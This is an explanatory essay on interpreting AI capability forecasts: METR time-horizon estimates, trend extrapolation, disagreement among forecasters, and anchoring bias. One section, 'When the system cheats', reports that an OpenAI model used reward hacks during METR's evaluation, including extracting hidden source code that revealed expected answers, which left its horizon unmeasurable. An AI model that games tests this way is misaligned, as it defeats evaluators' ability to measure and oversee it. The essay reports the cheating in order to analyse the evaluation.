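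Estimates of the 80% horizon depend even more on the model. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length. These lengths differ because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For example, a system with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty might have a 97% chance on an easier one and a 35% chance on a harder one, and the mean of those two is 66%.

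The reanalysis at first concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they described tasks of average difficulty. METR staff replied that their curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, so it already roughly accounts for the hard ones. The reanalysis's author conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong, but did not concede that the new estimates were. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, those estimates were about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks in general, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used a statistical model similar to the reanalysis's and got 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. A summary that quotes an 80% horizon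 in minutes should therefore state which definition and which statistical model it comes from.

### When the system cheats

Any of these curves requires every attempt to be scored as a pass or a fail, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that this decision determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR had detected cheating (reward hacks and other forbidden methods) at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

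| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating relies on an assumption about what the model could have done. Counting cheating as failure makes the score too low if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample. Here, it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

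METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains why with the analogy of a bathroom scale. Someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot expects to weigh a little more in boots, but if the scale shows over 3,000 pounds, the scale is wrong. A briefing that gave only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would correctly report the result of METR's standard method, but would make it look as reliable as any other result.

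More attempts at the same tasks would not help much, because the model could go on cheating. METR could close the loopholes or reword the instructions, since it believes that the wording affects how often models cheat. In the meantime, it relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. These suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and METR concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the developer's own data and on the assumption that the trend had not suddenly changed.

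### Extending the trend

To forecast when a system will reach some longer horizon, an analyst usually takes a current value and assumes that it will keep doubling at a steady rate. If one doubling takes D days, the time needed to get from 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is

D × log₂(167/12) = 3.8 × D

METR published three doubling times in January 2026, which differ mainly in how far back the data go.

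| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |

Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models would reach a month-long horizon in early 2027 on the fastest trend and in early 2028 on the slowest. All three doubling times date from before the March correction, which lowered the newest models' horizons most, so the corrected doubling times would probably be a little longer.

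The choice of start date matters about as much as the uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate. The middle trend gives 22 months from a starting point of 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, and 6 months from 66 hours, the top. The shape of the success curve matters much less, since starting from 8 hours instead of 12 adds two and a half months.

The mix of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend.

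Choosing between start dates requires some idea of why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to companies' rapidly growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and this kind of training works best. A trend from these fields may not apply to others.

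A different explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. If so, each advance could speed up the next, whereas budgets limit growth that comes from spending. There is too little public evidence to settle the question. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and, by Naam's account, judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent acceleration at the company. He also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

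Analysts also have to choose the shape of the trend. METR uses an exponential trend, which has a constant doubling time, because it fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejected a trend that levels off because there was no sign of slowing, and analysts cannot estimate a ceiling using only data from before any slowdown. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but weaker reasons to expect that growth to continue.

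The independent reanalysis compared other shapes for the trend and found that four fitted METR's newer data about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years of human work in July 2032, on average. With one form of accelerating growth it gets there in December 2029, and with a trend that levels off it almost never does. One of METR's authors objected that data going back to 2019 would favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

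A small change in the doubling time has a large effect over many doublings. Going from 12 hours to 125 years of work, counted as 250,000 hours, takes a little over 14 doublings. If the next doubling takes 131 days and the doubling time stays constant, this takes about 5 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about 3 years, and if each takes 10% more, over 10. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a setting of this kind, called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". METR's January note reported that changing it can move the arrival of the first AI system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing its value, so a forecast date from the model depends heavily on the forecasters' judgement.

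Exponential growth in METR's time horizon may not mean exponential growth in capability itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI benchmarks with a thermometer, on which each degree is the same increase in heat. No measure of AI capability has this property. Going from a 1-hour to a 2-hour horizon might be a larger or a smaller improvement than going from 100 hours to 200, although both are one doubling. A summary can report that the time horizon grew exponentially, but not that AI became exponentially more capable.

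METR has responded to criticism of its modelling by saying that most reasonable alternatives lower its recent estimates but leave them inside its published intervals. This is true of the alternative curves, which put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours or more, within the published range of 5 to 66 hours. But those intervals are very wide, and the response does not cover the scoring rule. Both alternative scoring rules put GPT-5.6 Sol above the top of its standard interval.

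METR has more confidence in the long-run slope than in any single model's horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and a horizon estimate that is 50% too high is off by only a little over half a doubling. The slope would be almost the same whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. This argument supports the doubling time since 2024 less strongly, because that trend covers fewer doublings and depends more on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

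A reliable slope can still give a poor forecast if growth speeds up. In January 2026, the forecaster in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* extended the long-run trend, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent pace continued. By early March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she already thought her forecast was much too low.

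Extrapolating the time horizon also changes what it means. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defined the horizon by the tasks that people and AI systems had attempted. The suite METR was using in spring 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Month-long projects usually involve working with other people, but none of METR's tasks required this. The suite also could not show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works alone, because no task distinguished between them.

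## Ensemble spread: what disagreement among models and forecasters shows

METR's twelve analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 form an *ensemble*, a set of answers to one question from several runs, models or people. The spread among the answers reflects only the errors that differ between members. A small spread does not by itself show that the answers are reliable, because all the members could be making the same mistake.

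### Runs, models and people

Weather forecasters made ensembles routine. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, and the paper *Long range subjective probability* notes that tiny errors in the starting data of weather simulations cause chaotic differences within weeks. Forecasting centres therefore run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. If 40 of 50 runs bring rain on Saturday, the chance of rain is roughly 80%. The spread shows how much the forecast depends on small measurement errors, but not whether the model is sound, since a model that handles fog badly will get fog wrong in all 50 runs.

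Climate scientists also compare models from different research centres, which represent clouds and other processes differently. They often compare the models' climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the generation of models available for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Runs of a single model could not have shown this uncertainty about model structure. But the range is not a confidence interval, because the models are not a random sample of all plausible models. The IPCC used observed warming and evidence from ancient climates as well as the models, and put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C.

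An ensemble of forecasters is harder to interpret, because people can differ in their information, their models and their judgement all at once.

| Members of the ensemble | Example from AI | Doubt that the spread shows | Error the members may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one system | METR's six attempts at each task | Chance in the system's behaviour | A faulty test or a weak set-up |
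| Different models of one quantity | METR's twelve analyses of Opus 4.6 | Model structure | Wrong human times, unrepresentative tasks |
| Different forecasters | Several experts' dates for one milestone | Differences in information, assumptions and judgement | Reliance on the same chart or trend |

### Disagreement between forecasts and doubt within them

Each member of an ensemble may have its own margin of error. Suppose one analyst expects an AI milestone in 2028 and another in 2032, each with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the central estimate) of three years. To combine the two forecasts with equal weight, one can use the law of total variance:

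Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

Here Y is the date and M is one of the two forecasts, chosen at random. The first term is the average variance within the forecasts, and the second is the variance between their central estimates. Each analyst's variance is 3², or 9, so the first term is 9. The central estimates each lie two years from their mean of 2030, so the second term is 2², or 4. The total variance is 13, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 years.

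Suppose two analysts forecast when a milestone will be reached. One gives a central estimate of 2028 and the other 2032, each with a standard deviation of three years. A briefing that says "experts expect this between 2028 and 2032" reports the disagreement between the analysts, which contributes 4 to the pooled variance, but omits their individual uncertainty, which contributes 9. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the pooled chance that the milestone falls between those dates is only about 41%. If both analysts had named 2030, the spread would have been zero, although each forecast would still have had a standard deviation of three years.

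The dropped part is large in real AI forecasts too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) analysed LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts. Across all its questions, the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the total variation. With an even split, the full standard deviation is √2 times that of the central estimates, or about 41% larger. Even this larger figure understates the uncertainty if the experts' own ranges are too narrow.

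Analysts can also divide the disagreement by subject. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. For a finance minister deciding what research to fund, this means that more capability tests might settle how fast AI is improving but would leave most of the experts' disagreement in place.

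Variance is a poor summary for a milestone that may never arrive, because a forecaster who gives "never" a 20% chance has no average date. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding also have a long tail of late dates, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. It is better to average the forecasters' probabilities for each year and then find the year by which the combined probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. This preserves both the disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty.

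### Errors that forecasters share

Averaging many forecasts reduces error if some are too high where others are too low. Suppose n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance to a tenth. With r = 0.6, averaging cuts it only to 0.64 of its original size, so the ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Using a hundred would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

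Shared error also makes the forecasts look more alike. Their expected variance around their own average is (1 − r)σ², so the visible spread is about 63% of a typical forecaster's real error at r = 0.6 and about 32% at r = 0.9. The group that agrees most closely may therefore be the one in which averaging more forecasts has reduced error the least.

No one can calculate r for forecasts of events that have not happened, but there are signs that it is well above zero. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five expert groups' estimates of how long it will take to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Every group had shortened its estimate in recent years. If the newer estimates are better, the older ones were all too long, and averaging them would not have removed the error.

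The formula also assumes that errors have a finite variance. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined expert forecasts whose outcomes were known and found that the errors of single-number forecasts appeared to have very fat tails. Extreme misses were so common that the average might never stabilize, even as more experts were added. For example, forecasts of 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2200 have a mean of about 2073 and a median of 2031. The outlier barely affects the median, but reporting only the median hides that one expert expects a very long wait.

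### When agreement is evidence

When several models give the same answer, people become more confident in it. The philosopher Wendy Parker examined this inference in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). One way to justify it is to show that at least one model in the ensemble is probably right, since an answer they all share is then probably right too. Showing this requires either that the ensemble has a good record on similar predictions or that there is reason to think it covers the plausible possibilities. Parker argued that the climate ensembles of the time did not meet this requirement for long-term predictions.

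A weaker claim is that agreement should raise confidence, even if it does not make the conclusion probable. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis H change by the factor

P(agreement | H is true) / P(agreement | H is false)

Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all five say yes. If their errors are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds of yes by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, which raises a 50% belief to nearly 99%. If the five are copies of one model, the odds are multiplied by only 0.7/0.3, and the belief rises to 70%. Parker also considered whether agreement makes a claim to have evidence more secure, because the claim could survive the failure of one model's assumptions. She concluded that none of these arguments, on its own, justified special confidence when current climate models agree.

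Her conclusion is only about agreement and doesn't affect the other evidence for global warming. Another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, has argued that agreement among climate models is evidence when the models share a causal core, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and varied evidence supports that core. On her view, a shared assumption is a weakness only if it lacks independent support.

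Climate models share a good deal of code. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman grouped models by how similar their outputs were. Most new models closely resembled their predecessors, and some resembled models from other centres with which they had exchanged ideas or code. Counting every model as independent therefore gives too much weight to large groups of related models. Knutti and other colleagues later proposed weighting each model by how well it matches observations and how little it resembles the others, so that two identical copies each get half the weight that one would get alone.

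The same problem arises in AI forecasting. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when an *automated coder* would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three gave quite similar dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was struck that the methods had agreed independently, and he became slightly more confident.

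For the uplift method, he guessed that the present speed-up was 2 times and that the speed-up at the milestone would be 20 times, and he assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. But he also thought that the present speed-up might be as low as 1.04 times, in which case the growth would take about 44 months. The agreement was between central guesses, each with a wide range around it.

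The three methods are also less independent than they look. In the full model, each method sets the level of capability at which the automated coder arrives, and the same projections of computing and research growth convert that level into a date. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. The forecasters also acknowledge in a footnote to the update that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw results from a simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. Agreement among the three methods is some evidence against a large error peculiar to one of them, but it deserves much less weight than agreement among three independent forecasts would.

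### Forecasts of 2026 that can and cannot be compared

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gave different median dates from Kokotajlo and Lifland for the automated coder. Soon afterwards, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported LEAP's answers about AGI. Superforecasters are people with strong forecasting records.

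| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The two dates for the automated coder are forecasts of the same milestone, so the gap between them reflects a real disagreement. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland used the group's model to explain the gap. Kokotajlo assumed that the time horizon doubles every 4 months, and Lifland assumed every 4.5. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's version moved the date from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also assumed that an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of 1 year, while Lifland assumed 125 years. Changing both values moved the date to December 2029, close to the November 2029 date from Lifland's own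 settings. Lifland's overall median was later still because he also weighed considerations outside the model, including an intuition that coding tools would take longer to reach the milestone.

Most of the gap inside the model therefore comes from one structural assumption. The two men had the same METR data but disagreed about how reliable an automated coder must be, how long its tasks are, and how to count the time when many people work on a task in parallel. More runs on METR's existing tasks, which took people 30 hours at most, would do little to settle these disagreements.

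Each man's own uncertainty could easily exceed the two-year gap between them. The August update also gave the views of a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. He thought the model's estimates of a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident. He lowered them to 60% and 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that an automated coder arrives after 2034 or never. Individual views can also be unstable. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found that he was close to Lifland on this milestone.

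The LEAP date cannot be averaged with the other two because it forecasts a different event. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated coder, by contrast, has to replace programmers at one company. The mean of 2028, 2030 and 2050 is 2036, which is not a forecast of either event.

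The 2050 median is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. For someone who held both views, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, somewhere between the panel's median of 2050 and its 75% point of 2065. The summary "Experts expect AGI in 2050" omits both the definition of AGI and the condition, which lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to 40%.

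The different definitions do not explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which on skill alone is a higher standard than LEAP's. According to a reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a copy of the August post, Kokotajlo's median for this was less than two and a half years away, so early 2029 at the latest. Part of the remaining gap may come from the conditions attached to the forecasts. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The LEAP question does not assume this, and it also takes cost into account and resolves only when the panel agrees. Two decades is a lot for these conditions to explain, so the two groups probably also disagree about the technology.

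LEAP respondents forecast when an AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts at least 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI reached that success rate on tasks of up to 1.5 hours, so 8 hours was 2.4 doublings away. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months, that would take about 10 months, until early 2027. This disagreement will resolve within a few years, and the result will be some evidence about whose longer-range assumptions to trust.

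LEAP also asked participants to forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecasts were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months left in the year, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, while Naam's later comparison used 4 hours. The three groups' forecasts were probably all too low, even though the groups had very different expertise and agreed closely.

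The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes LEAP's next two waves, which covered the risks and benefits of AI. The AI Futures Project's August update moved its dates slightly earlier, but the absolute gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts stayed about the same. Both sides of the exchange in the comments found that troubling.

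### What a panel median hides

A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 30% to 81%. Someone planning research funding might reasonably act differently at 30% than at 81%.

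A stable average can also hide changes in individual forecasts. LEAP twice asked its members how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where electricity is at level 8. Over nine months, the experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one.

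Whether averaging improves a forecast depends on where the truth lies. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, though the best forecaster may still beat the average forecast. Averaging helps most when the truth lies between the forecasts. If the automated coder arrives in 2029, forecasts of 2028 and 2030 are each wrong by a year and their average is exactly right. If it arrives in 2035, the forecasts are wrong by seven and five years and their average is wrong by six. The individual squared errors then average 37, and the squared error of the average forecast is 36, so averaging barely helps.

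Averaging is a worse guide when forecasters hold two different theories. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes a 25-fold gap between the economic projections of two prominent economists, Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. Both accept that AI already has an impact, but they disagree about whether its present limitations will last or whether it will go on to do the complex, context-dependent work where most economic value lies. If the lower projection is 1 unit, the higher is 25, the arithmetic mean is 13 and the geometric mean is 5. Neither theory predicts 5 or 13, and a government that planned for either number might be badly prepared for both outcomes. A summary should give both projections, name the disputed assumption and describe what evidence would favour one side.

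Forecasters also have to decide whether to settle their differences before publishing. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* thought that an organisation speaking to the public with one voice should probably have a simpler, unified message, but otherwise preferred a variety of views without pressure to conform. Some convergence has already happened. Kokotajlo cited survey data suggesting a doubling time for coding uplift of about 3.5 months, but set his own at 5, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher. This may well have improved his estimate, since they could know something he did not. But any later agreement between him and Lifland on that number counts for less, because his estimate already draws on Lifland's opinion.

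## Anchoring: the pull of the number already in mind

Kokotajlo had a good reason to move his estimate towards Lifland's, but people also move their estimates towards uninformative numbers. *Anchoring* occurs when a number already in mind shifts a later estimate by more than the number warrants as evidence. A headline figure from a competent tester is evidence, so it is reasonable to move an estimate some way towards it. Only the excess shift is an error, and it is hard to measure outside a laboratory.

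### The wheel that stopped at 10 or 65

The standard demonstration comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched the spin of a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

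The result of a spin has no bearing on the membership of the United Nations, so two groups of perfect reasoners would have given the same answers on average. Psychologists express the size of the pull as an index:

(median after high number − median after low number) / (high number − low number)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the wheel's numbers did.

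Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number already in mind and adjust too little. A later explanation is that asking whether an answer is above or below 65, for example, brings to mind reasons why it might be near 65.

The effect has held up well in large studies, except in one where the number was openly random. Richard Klein and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), put four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced a strong effect. But the numbers in these questions were deliberately too high or too low, so participants could have taken them as hints. When Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) used an openly random price for a bottle of wine, it made no detectable difference to what a large sample of people would accept for the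 bottle. The effect therefore seems more dependable when a number looks as though it might mean something, as a published test result always does.

### Other things people call anchoring

People also say that someone is "anchored" when they revise an existing belief slowly. This may be a mistake or sensible, depending on how strong the new evidence is. In a few settings we know its strength exactly, as in an example the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red. The odds that this is the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. That is far too small a change from the initial 50%, and they have no private knowledge about the chips that could justify it.

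Outside such games, the correct amount of movement depends on what the person already knew. If a prior belief and a forecast come from independent evidence, and both have bell-shaped uncertainty, the revised estimate is

w × forecast + (1 − w) × prior, where w = s² / (s² + f²)

with s the standard deviation of the person's own belief and f that of the forecast. Suppose an official expects 3.5°C of warming, give or take 0.5°C, and sees a forecast of 3.0°C. If she thinks the forecast is as reliable as her own view, she should move to 3.25°C. If she thinks its error is typically twice as large, w is 0.2 and she should move only to 3.4°C. Someone watching might call the second revision stubborn, but the arithmetic is correct in both cases. What might be wrong is her opinion of the forecast.

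Central bankers use "anchored" as praise when the public's long-run inflation expectations stay near the official target even after a jump in prices. If the target is 2% and an oil shock pushes inflation to 5%, people who still expect 2% in ten years' time are making a reasonable inference about what the bank will do. Their expectation would become an error only if the bank gave up the target and they failed to notice. A finance ministry official may therefore hear "the minister's view is well anchored" as a compliment.

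AI researchers often use "anchoring" even more loosely. In March, METR (2026) asked readers "not to over-anchor" on its noise-corrected time horizons. Those figures are relevant but very uncertain, so METR was asking readers to give them the right weight. Of all these meanings of "anchoring", only being pulled toward an irrelevant number is an error by definition.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

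The most relevant experiment on policymakers tested how they revise their beliefs. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Over half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

Interviewers first asked each person how likely it was that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges. Most people thought 2–3°C was the most likely outcome, followed closely by 3–4°C. The median probability for less than 2°C was 8%, although the conference was about to adopt a goal of staying "well below" 2°C. Only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the answers. Their main findings also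 held with the raw answers.

The interviewers then described a future in which emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and showed each participant one of three charts, chosen at random, of the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. All three charts had a box covering the central 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. The first had only the box and line, the second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. Participants then gave probabilities for the same four temperature ranges again.

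Nineteen percent of the policymakers adopted the models' distribution almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. Overall, the policymakers' second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecasts.

The researchers later repeated the main parts of the experiment with European MBA students, who had spent months preparing to play national delegations in a simulated negotiation. (The paper gives their number as 140 in the main text and 113 in the description of methods.)

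| | Policymakers | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2–3°C likeliest | Similar |
| Median confidence in first answer, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Adopted the forecasts almost exactly | 19% | 25% |
| Effect of showing every model | Closer to the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C | No significant effect |

The 6-point difference in exact adoption could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is between 4.5 and 5 points. The students' answers were closer to the forecasts on average, which is stronger evidence that the groups differed.

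Bosetti and colleagues describe the result as a notable anchoring effect, much more pronounced among policymakers, and recommend showing every model in future reports. Charts were assigned at random, so the chart probably did cause the policymakers' answers to change, but the reason is less clear. The full chart may have helped simply by giving people the information they needed to reproduce the models' distribution. Anyone who sees 30 dots can count how many fall between 2 and 3°C, whereas someone given a mean and a 90% range has to guess the shape in between. The students' result does not contradict this, because a test with fewer than 50 students per chart could have missed a moderate effect.

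### Whether the negotiators made a mistake

Slow revision in Paris does not prove bias. The paper itself notes that people who know nothing about the disputes over climate models might as well adopt the models' projections, while people who know about the disputes could reasonably give more weight to their own views. Even someone who fully trusted the models need not have copied the chart, because the share of models in a range is not necessarily the probability that warming will fall there.

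The policymakers' first answers may already have reflected the models. Those answers were in line with estimates published before the conference, which put warming under the pledges at 2.7°C to 3.5°C. Anyone who had relied on those estimates would have been wrong to treat a chart of similar models as wholly new evidence.

The two questions also differed, since the first left emissions after 2030 open and the second fixed them. A delegate might think that constant emissions and steep cuts are equally likely, and put the chance of more than 3°C at 60% with constant emissions and 10% with steep cuts. Her first answer would be 35%. Once the interviewer specifies constant emissions, her answer should rise to 60% even if she never looks at the chart. A researcher would record a change of 25 percentage points that had nothing to do with the climate models. The change of question could also cancel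 out a delegate's response to the chart.

The active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that they may have been wary of departing from their country's position, so some of their answers may not have reflected their beliefs. The confidence results partly fit this explanation. Among the other policymakers, those who were surer of their first answer ended up further from the forecasts, as one would expect if confidence made them hold on to it, but confidence made no difference among negotiators.

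A better experiment would ask about the same emissions path throughout and randomly divide the participants before anyone had answered. Half would state an estimate before seeing the forecasts, and the other half would see the forecasts straight away. The groups would have the same knowledge, doubts and national interests on average, so any difference between their final answers would come from having stated a number first. Some of that difference could still be a legitimate benefit, because answering first might help people recall something useful.

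To isolate the error, researchers could start with a visibly random number, asking some participants whether the chance of exceeding 3°C was above or below 15% and others whether it was above or below 75%. A difference between those groups could only come from anchoring. Researchers would need a separate test, using questions with known outcomes, to find out whether people generally give forecasts too little weight. They could then calculate what weight would have given the smallest errors and compare it with the weight people used. For AI, they could ask about the measured horizon of the next leading model, which is usually known within months.

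Without such a design, it is easy to mistake a good forecast for an anchored one. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, started from a long-run trend, which is relevant evidence and a sensible starting point. Because her median of 24 hours was close to the trend's 20 hours or so, it looked like the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman described. She also moved away from the trend quickly. By March 5, after learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, she guessed that the best horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

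### The 14.5 hours that METR corrected

A correction tests anchoring more cleanly than a new forecast does, because the old number should sometimes have no weight. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026, and corrected its calculation on March 3, according to its update log, which does not include the original value. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) puts that value at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR's later figure of 11 hours 59 minutes is 17% lower, which is consistent with its statement that the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

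Both estimates came from the same test results. The first contained a mistake in the fitting procedure, so it adds no information to the second, and a perfect reasoner would discard it. Someone who compromised on 13 hours would have an anchoring index of (13 − 12)/(14.5 − 12), or 0.4. If METR had instead added new tasks, the old estimate would still have been partly relevant, and some compromise might have been right.

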